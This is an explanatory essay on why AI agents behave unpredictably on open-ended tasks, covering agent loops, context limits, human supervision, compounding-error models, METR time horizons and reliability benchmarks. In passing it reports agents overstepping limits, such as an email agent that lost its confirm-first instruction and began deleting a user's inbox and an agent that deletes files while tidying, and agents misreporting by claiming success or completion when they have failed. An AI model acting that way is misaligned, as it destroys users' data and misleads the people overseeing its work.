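# Why AI agents behave unpredictably on open-ended tasks, and what grounded data and human supervision can do about it

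## What an agent is, and what an open-ended task leaves it to decide

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Given a goal, an agent chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. It can continue for hours without anyone typing anything, whereas a chatbot waits for a new message after each answer. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer requests and process expenses. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the field as settling on much the same definition.

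An agent's behaviour becomes hard to predict when its goal is broad and its instructions leave a lot open. Two runs of the same task can end differently. An agent can take a step its user did not anticipate, or report success when it has failed. Developers try to limit this by grounding the agent, which means basing its conclusions and actions on records or observations that someone can check. They also let people approve or stop what it does.

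### The agent loop

Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. In one example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. A program around the model, called the harness, adds text before the request and sends it all to the model. The added text contains general instructions, a description of each tool, the rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and the name of the folder the agent is working in.

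The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. In Bolin's example, it requests the command that prints the README. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the request and its output to the end of the text, and sends everything back to the model. The model now has the file's contents in its input and can request an edit, which the harness also carries out. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool request, here an announcement that it has added the diagram. That message ends the turn, even if the diagram is poor. Bolin's user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with the entire history attached.

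The model retains nothing between calls, so whatever an agent "remembers" about a run is in the text that the harness sends. The context window limits the length of that text. It is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can handle in one call, including its own reply. A few hundred tool calls can fill it. Even before the window is full, models recall details less accurately as more text is added, an effect that engineers call context rot. Anthropic says this happens in every model, though more gradually in some.

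Harnesses deal with the limited context window in two main ways. The first is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The second is to have the agent write notes to a file outside the window and read them back later. A version of Claude that plays Pokémon uses such notes to map the places it has explored and keep tallies over thousands of game steps.

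Both methods require deciding what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that such irreversible choices can cause failures. The design it describes keeps a complete log of the run outside the context window, so the harness can fetch old events again. The user's instructions can also be lost. A rule typed in the first minute is a small part of a long text by the third hour, and a careless summary can drop it.

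The same post gives an example of how closely model and harness depend on each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early as its context window filled, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the window and start afresh. The next model they tried in the same harness, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, so the resets were no longer useful. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) makes the broader point that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together, and that a well-trained model can still go wrong because of a badly configured harness or a tool that permits too much.

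### A bounded task and an open-ended one

The instruction "refund order 1234 if it is under 30 days old" specifies both the action and the condition, and the job ends when the customer has received either the refund or an explanation of why it was refused. A programmer could write most of it as ordinary code and use a model only to word the reply. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such a system a workflow, and recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or set the path in advance.

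"Run this shop at a profit" is an open-ended task, and Anthropic has tried something close to it with a real shop, in a trial called Project Vend. The instruction gives the agent a goal and leaves it to decide nearly everything else, starting with how to reach that goal. It could raise prices, look for a cheaper supplier or advertise. Some routes to a goal are hard to guess beforehand. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that is told to reduce customer churn, finds that customers leave more often when their sales representative sits in a noisy area, and starts writing to the facilities team about office layouts.

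The agent also has to decide what limits apply. The instruction about the shop doesn't rule out misleading a customer or signing a five-year lease. People leave such things out because another person would take them for granted. The same framework describes an agent that is asked to "organize my files", deletes what look like duplicates and rebuilds the whole folder structure. Priorities are also left to the agent, since raising profit this month can mean losing customers next year, and the agent hasn't been told how to weigh one against the other.

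An agent also has to decide when to ask the user, since it will sometimes guess wrong if it never asks and will save nobody any work if it asks about everything. In Anthropic's example, a company's system rejects an expense claim because a hotel cost more than the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, and it might pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. An agent can look up some missing information, like this cap, but other decisions depend on a preference that only the user can provide, and it is hard to tell which is which.

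Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop. Running a shop has no final step. Even when a task has an end, agents are poor judges of whether they have reached it. Osmani observes in *Long-running Agents* that models asked whether they are done answer yes more often than they should. Partly for this reason, many harnesses set a maximum number of steps, which limits the cost of a run but doesn't show that the work is complete.

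Open-endedness is a matter of degree. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) use the word for environments with no fixed end state, time limit or final objective, and concede that no system is absolutely open-ended, because its design and instructions always constrain it somewhat. They gave a four-billion-parameter model tools for reading and writing files and let it set its own tasks. It followed long, detailed instructions reliably, even across several files. It failed on deliberately vague requests, sometimes by giving up too early and sometimes by exploring too little. These observations are informal and the model is tiny by current standards, so they are limited evidence of how well a leading model would cope. They do suggest that carrying out steps and choosing them are separate abilities, and that a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

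### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call agents unpredictable may mean that outcomes differ from run to run. Part of the cause is how models produce text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In an agent, a different draw can produce a different command and so a different result, which affects every later step. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, made behaviour more reproducible by setting their models to temperature 0, which in principle always selects the most probable token. Results can still differ, because websites and databases change between runs. Some variation is harmless, as when two runs take their steps in a different order but issue the same refund.

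Others mean that the agent did something nobody foresaw, which can happen without any randomness. An agent that deletes apparent duplicates whenever someone asks it to tidy files may do so on every run and still surprise each new user. Developers can be surprised too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of entire runs.

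The remaining sense is a failure that neither the agent nor the user predicts. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes what happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had tried an email agent on a test inbox for weeks, and it had behaved well. On her real inbox, the agent lost the instruction to pause and ask for confirmation and began deleting everything, and Yue ran to the computer to stop it. The weeks of testing had given no sign that this would happen. The agent couldn't have been much help either, because it could no longer check its actions against the instruction it had lost.

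The distinction matters for measurement. Repeating a task many times will show variation, but an agent can make the same unwanted deletion in all of a hundred runs. A success rate of 90% also does not show whether the other 10% of runs ended in an error message or in a confident false report.

### What ties an agent to the facts

The refund agent needs the date of order 1234 to apply the 30-day rule, and it can look that up. Fetching records during the run is the most familiar form of grounding. Claude Code, for example, keeps file names and stored queries and loads the contents only when a step needs them, so it doesn't rely on an index that has gone out of date. Anthropic notes that searching takes longer than reading prepared material, and that an agent without good guidance can use up its context window on dead ends. Any errors in the database will also appear in the records the agent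 fetches.

After the agent acts, the payment system returns a confirmation or an error, which shows what the action did in a way that no record fetched beforehand could. Anthropic calls such results "ground truth" and considers them crucial at each step. Coding agents get good feedback because they can run a program's tests and correct their work, although Anthropic adds that people still have to review whether the code suits the wider system. The shop agent gets much poorer feedback, because its sales figures arrive late and it can't tell from them which of forty decisions made the difference.

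When neither a record nor a result settles a question, an agent relies on what its model learned in training. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how these systems developed, describes the knowledge in a model's parameters as quick to use but lossy, static after training and hard to audit or update. Retrieval from outside sources makes up for some of these weaknesses. Training also shapes what an agent does when the choice is left to it. When Nachkov and colleagues let their agent pick its own projects, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a series of programs to test for special kinds of number, all common exercises in the material that models learn from. Developers can also use training to shape an agent's choices deliberately. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing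 rather than making assumptions.

### Where a person can step in

Supervision is tightest when a person approves each action. By default, Claude Code can read files in the folder where it starts without asking, but it asks the user's permission before changing anything. Users can also grant standing permission for routine steps. Approving each action suits short tasks, but over dozens of actions the prompts become a nuisance, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to them.

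A person can instead approve a plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent lays out what it intends to do, and the user edits or accepts the whole plan before the agent acts. This shifts the user's attention from individual commands to strategy, where Anthropic finds that users most want a say. But an agent often encounters situations its plan did not cover, and the user's initial approval does not extend to them.

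Someone who watches the agent work and can interrupt it can oversee the steps that weren't planned, but only if they can follow what they see. Claude Code displays a live to-do list for this purpose. Anthropic says it hasn't settled how much to show, because users can't judge whether the agent is on track if they see too little, and too much detail overwhelms them. Following the work is even harder when agents pass parts of a job to other agents working in parallel, because there are then several threads to follow.

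Finally, a person can review the result, as Bolin's user did with the diagram. A consultant in Goldman's article describes a client who wanted to automate all communication with investors. The agent wrote good drafts, but it could not detect when an investor was losing interest, so a human had to decide whether to send each email. Review works there because a draft can wait, but it comes too late when the agent has already emptied an inbox.

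### From 2023 to late 2026

The first widely known agents built on language models appeared in 2023. Programs such as AutoGPT fed a model's output back to it as the next prompt, and many runs went in circles or stalled. That year, Kinniment and colleagues at the evaluation nonprofit METR tested four agents, built on versions of GPT-4 and Claude, on 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and got many individual steps right, but they consistently failed to overcome difficulties along the way. The test rules allowed for ending a run that got stuck in a repetitive loop. When the context window overflowed, the software running the agent discarded the earliest actions. Zhang and colleagues describe agents of this generation as so fragile that a badly formatted command or one failed tool call could derail a whole run.

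Agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) estimates that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. Progress has been more uneven on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

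An explanation of unpredictability has to cover capable agents as well as weak ones. The agents of 2023 were erratic partly because they were weak, so it was reasonable to expect better models to fix the problem, and they did fix much of the looping. But the agent that emptied Yue's inbox had managed the same work for weeks, and OpenAI had to pause a model that it describes as able to solve hard open problems.

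## What theory predicts about long runs

The simplest model treats a long run as a chain of N steps, each of which succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before it. A single mistake ruins the run, so the whole run succeeds with probability p^N. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that at 99% per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps. By 300 steps it is about 5%.

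This shows how quickly small error rates add up, but it assumes nobody can fix a mistake. Coding agents, for example, often fix their work after a test fails.

### Adding recovery

Wang and colleagues allow for repair by modeling a run as clean, contaminated or failed. A run starts clean, and at each step while it is clean, it has a probability q of becoming contaminated, meaning the agent has made an error and is still working from it. For instance, the agent may have misread an order date but not yet paid the refund. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, if the agent finds and undoes the error, or fails for good with probability b. Otherwise the agent carries the error into the next step.

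Suppose an agent makes an error on one step in a hundred (q = 0.01), and each uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ending the run in failure (b = 0.05). If the agent never recovers from errors (r = 0), only 17% of runs have not failed after 200 steps, and some of those still contain an error. If it has a 50% chance of repairing an uncorrected error at each step (r = 0.5), 84% of runs survive, because the agent is ten times as likely to repair an error as to fail from it, and only about one error in eleven ends the run. Without recovery, the agent would have to make only about one error per thousand steps to do as well. Starting from no recovery, raising r to just 0.1 increases survival from 17% to 54%, while halving the error rate instead increases it to 41%.

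Detecting and undoing errors can therefore matter more than avoiding them, provided there is time between the error and the damage. If b is 0.5 instead of 0.05, survival with r = 0.5 drops from 84% to 37%. Recovery helps little when an error does its damage at once, as when an agent deletes the wrong emails. The remaining option is to lower q, for example by making the agent ask before it deletes anything.

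All these values are illustrative, and r is probably the hardest to raise. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues read, the transcript already contained evidence of the error, but no agent acted on it. Outside checks may help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews results on a travel-planning test with many simultaneous constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10% on their own and about 65% in the best combination with external programs that check plans. The systems differed in other ways too, so checking may not explain the whole gain.

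### Time horizons and the half-life

Steps are a poor unit for comparing tasks, because one step may only read a file while another rewrites a program. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The result measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks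 they complete.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. He suggested that an agent that has not yet failed has roughly the same chance of failing in each further minute of human-equivalent work, however far it has come. This chance is called the hazard. If so, the success rate declines exponentially with task length, like the number of atoms remaining in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

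Under this model, the horizon at any other success rate s is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(s)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's data and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves despite having one parameter fewer. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The inference about recovery is weak, because a constant hazard is compatible with either good or bad recovery. Good recovery lowers the hazard without changing its shape. In the three-state model with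 r = 0.5, for example, the hazard still settles within a few steps at a nearly constant level, about 0.0009 per step.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would imply. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. The pattern could also come from pooling people of different ability, and pooling turned out to matter for agents too.

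### Ord's revision, and the latest horizons

*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the probability of surviving to length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k). The hazard is constant if k = 1, as in Ord's original model, but declines during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards at every length but about the same k.

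With k = 0.6, an agent does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. It completes a task twice as long as its horizon 35% of the time instead of 25%. The differences at high success rates are much larger, as the formulas show for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard (k = 1) | Longest task, declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
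|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, as the forum user tdo (2025) relays in *tdko's Shortform*. From the 50% figure, a constant hazard predicts 44 minutes at 80%. The revised model, with k = 0.6, predicts 21 minutes, which is closer to METR's estimate, at least for this agent.

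The 99% horizon in the bottom row of the table deserves little trust. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs that level of reliability. METR does not publish them. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

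Even the 50% horizons of recent models are rough estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in METR's test suite, and METR often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a human. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The following month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its ability. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The estimate that GPT-6 Astra can do a task that takes a human a working week is well above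 the 16 hours that METR's suite could reliably measure in May.

Each doubling of the horizon also does not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, rather than assuming it. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

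### Why one curve cannot show how hazard changes

METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The curve therefore reflects both differences between tasks and chance within each task, so a 50% success rate does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every task.

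Such a mixture can look like a declining hazard. Suppose that, at every task length, the agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It would then complete 59% of one-hour tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. If we treat those figures as the share of runs that have not failed after one, two and four hours, a fifth of the surviving runs fail in the second hour but only about a tenth in each of the next two. The hazard is constant within every task, but it appears to halve because runs on the hard tasks fail early and most of the remaining runs are on easy ones.

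Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote. METR's curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that if β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with either constant or rising hazards can produce exactly that curve. A Weibull estimate of 0.6 across tasks shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave 0.53, lower than the typical estimate that had persuaded Ord.

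A β above 1 would be more informative, because in Zhao's model only a rising hazard can produce it. But estimates of β depend on the fitting method. METR's two horizons for GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.8, while Zhao's fit to METR's older data gives 1.11.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once provides some of the missing information. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed half the time. Researchers use pass^k to mean the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. This k is unrelated to the k in the Weibull curve.

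In Zhao's model, two runs accumulate twice the hazard of one. Two runs are therefore as likely to both succeed on a task of length t as one run is to succeed on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t, where k is now the Weibull shape within a task. The longer task is twice as long if hazard is constant (k = 1), 1.4 times as long if k = 2, and about 3.2 times as long if k = 0.6. Comparing the success curves for single runs and pairs gives an estimate of k.

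Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a declining hazard in any of the main analyses. For leading models, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, nine of ten such models had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten did. Errors in the estimated task lengths, or differences between the kinds of task, could therefore explain the apparent rise.

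The method also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Success or failure at the end of a run usually cannot test this, because the final scores look the same whether the agent's hazard rises as it works or the longer task was harder from the start.

### Four experiments on the same first steps

Zhao tested the assumption with arithmetic problems that the model could do one step at a time. Each problem gave a starting number and two lists, a and b. The model had to multiply the current number by the next entry in a, add the next entry in b, write down the result and continue. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step one, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps had to come from the surrounding context. Each of the four experiments used 100 new problems and eight runs at each length, and Zhao preregistered the main tests.

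In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there. When the problem continued to step 48, the model got those 24 steps right in 573 runs, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. In two more experiments with the same model, accuracy fell by between 9.5 and 14 points. The fourth experiment used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with problems of 48 and 96 steps, and accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer problems.

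Under Qwen's recommended settings, most of the extra failures on the longer problem came just before the point where the shorter one would have ended. Among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed somewhere in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of cases when the problem ended there, and in 13.4% when more steps followed.

To find the cause, Zhao gave the models long lists but asked for only the first half of the results. For Qwen, the longer lists accounted for nearly all of the effect, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far too few to strain its context window. For gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half, and asking for more results also had a clear effect. Longer lists also led Qwen to write longer reasoning, so the experiments could not separate the difficulty of finding an entry from that of keeping a longer chain of reasoning on track.

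These results undermine using p^N to extrapolate from short tasks, because the per-step success rate p fell as the number of steps N rose. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate fell back to about that of a short problem. This suggests that an agent could divide long work in the same way, but only if something verifies the intermediate result before the next part begins.

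The evidence comes from two small models doing one kind of arithmetic, without tools or a changing environment. It shows that the assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in agents' work.

### What the models leave out

Errors also depend on one another. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. Accuracy on later steps fell. In another case, a GPT-4 coding agent eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. That comparison is weaker evidence because failed edits are more common on hard problems. If errors do make later errors more likely, q rises after the first one, and early detection helps even more than the three-state model implies.

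*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats independent errors as a useful baseline that the evidence does not confirm. Some studies in the survey found warning signs in a run before it failed, and others found that failures cluster at particular stages. In long business simulations, capable models did well in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. An average success rate hides this difference between runs. The three-state model can reproduce part of it if r is very small, so that a contaminated run stays contaminated. But the model does not predict which runs will derail, and Chen and colleagues find no general theory that does.

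All these models also need a definition of failure. METR's tasks have clear criteria that software can score, and METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. An instruction such as "run this shop at a profit" has no agreed final state, and there is often no fact about whether a given step was correct, so p has no clear meaning. An agent can carry out every step competently and still pursue the wrong thing. When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first.

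## Experiments that run the same task many times

Suppose two agents each score 60% on one run of a 100-task test. The first has a 60% chance of solving each task, while the second always solves the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40. Their scores don't show this difference, yet a company could rely on the second agent for those 60 tasks and couldn't rely on the first for any.

Averaging pass^k over all the tasks distinguishes such agents. The chance that five runs of a task all succeed (pass^5) is 0.6^5, or about 8%, for the first agent and 60% for the second. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@5 is 99% for the first agent and again 60% for the second. A large gap between the two measures means that success depends heavily on chance. Pass@k is suitable when a user can try several times and recognise a good answer, and pass^k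 when every run counts, as in paying refunds.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, running each task three times per model. Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost the same average success rate (58.9% and 59.4%), but Qwen succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks (its pass^3) and Gemini on 42.5%. Across all models, 31% of model-task pairs had both successful and failed runs. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another run of the same task, so the model was capable of them.

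The gap can be much wider on hard problems. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on tasks from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. The agent solved 11 of the 34 hardest tasks at least once, but only one all three times.

This variation may not show in the overall score, because tasks gained in one run offset tasks lost in another. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of open-ended scientific discovery, the percentage of problems an agent solved changed little between runs, but its results on individual problems varied. The main results, based on one run per agent, had attributed differences on particular problems to some agents being better at them than others. For the two leading agents, the variation between runs was larger than those differences, so some of the apparent strengths were probably due to chance.

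### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure how reliable agents are. The Princeton team took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures for them.

| Dimension | Measures | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Repeated runs of the same task |
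| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence and its actual results |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | The agent's actions and a list of rules |

The formula for outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs that succeed on a task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. Five failures also score 1. This keeps consistency separate from ability, but it means that an agent that fails nearly every run can score close to 1. An agent that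 succeeded by coin flip would average 0.2 over five runs, so the scale doesn't start at zero in practice.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or pay refunds. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The second was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

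Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it, but runs still differed. One cause is that tiny rounding errors vary with how busy a server is and how it groups requests. In further rounds, the team used five rewordings of each instruction, changed the data format, or made tools fail with 20% probability.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can fail in more ways on the open web, which GAIA tasks use, than with τ-bench's fixed set of airline tools, though they accept that the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and other respects. Each GAIA question has a definite answer, so the tasks are open-ended only in how an agent reaches it.

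Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run, but in a different order. Their use of tokens and computing time also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The symmetrical formula may also be part of the reason, because a weak model that fails every time gets a high outcome score.

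Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well. Rewording the request did more damage. On GAIA, it made several models markedly less accurate, perhaps because a different reading of the request can start an entirely different search. It hardly affected most leading models on τ-bench, where a slightly different reading still leads to the same few tools.

Recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but every model was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, which is whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. If an agent is well calibrated but discriminates poorly, its user may know that a fifth of its answers are wrong but not which ones.

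The newest models also broke fewer rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation on τ-bench. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, so these figures are less certain than the success rates. The study also used only one harness per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks. The published version corrects an earlier draft's outcome-consistency calculation, so figures quoted from the draft may be wrong.

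### When the tools always give the same answer

On the live web, two runs may differ because a page changed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) rules this out by using ten simulated tools, including an inbox, a calendar and a product database, that always return the same output for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The temperature was 1.0, a common default, so the runs included the ordinary randomness of text generation.

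The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they used and in what order. The average similarity between two runs of the same task was 0.87, where 1 means an identical sequence. The arguments they gave to the tools, such as search terms or the text of an email, were less alike, at 0.69. This figure somewhat overstates how much the arguments differed, because calling a different tool at the same step also counts as a mismatch in arguments.

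Vague requests increased both kinds of variation. One clear task was to find Alice's email address and send her a given message, while one vague task was "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Similarity of arguments fell from 0.72 on clear tasks to 0.52 on vague ones, and similarity of tool sequences fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Yagubyan concludes that developers gain more consistency by clarifying a task than by changing the model. That seems too strong, since only four tasks were vague and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, was clearly less consistent than the others in its choice of tools.

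Agents failed more often when the sequence of tools they used varied more between runs. Where the sequences were most alike, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% where they were less alike. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools had no clear relation to success. Hard tasks may cause both erratic sequences and wrong results, so forcing an agent to repeat one sequence might not make it more accurate.

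In 60% of cases where two runs diverged, the first difference came in the first two steps. Yagubyan therefore suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a known good run. But even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so most differences had to come early. An agent has many more chances to diverge in a job of several hundred steps.

### Steady errors and scattered errors

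An agent that gives the wrong refund every time has a different fault from one that gives a different wrong refund each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the balance between the two. They split a model's error into bias, a steady tendency towards a particular wrong result, and variance, the scatter between runs:

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, both summed over a set of questions. It is 0 if the errors are the same on every run and 1 if they have no consistent component.

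In the coding experiments, a program either passes or fails each test. If a share p of runs pass a test, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence for that test is p. It is 0 for a test that the agent always fails and 0.9 for one that it passes nine times out of ten. For a collection of equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a test that failed in one run passes in another.

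Multiple-choice questions needed a different formula because the models gave a probability for each option. For these questions, bias measures how far a model's average forecast is from the correct answer, and variance measures how far its individual forecasts are from that average. Two alternative formulas gave similar results.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

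Models may reason longer only because a question is harder. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. They found the same pattern when they split the runs of each coding task by number of actions.

Model size had mixed effects. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less scattered. On the hardest questions, they were about as scattered as those of smaller models or somewhat more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards a minimum. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models improved faster at aiming for the minimum than at reaching it reliably.

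A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. But an agent can't average emails it has already sent, so averaging suits steps that don't have to take effect immediately.

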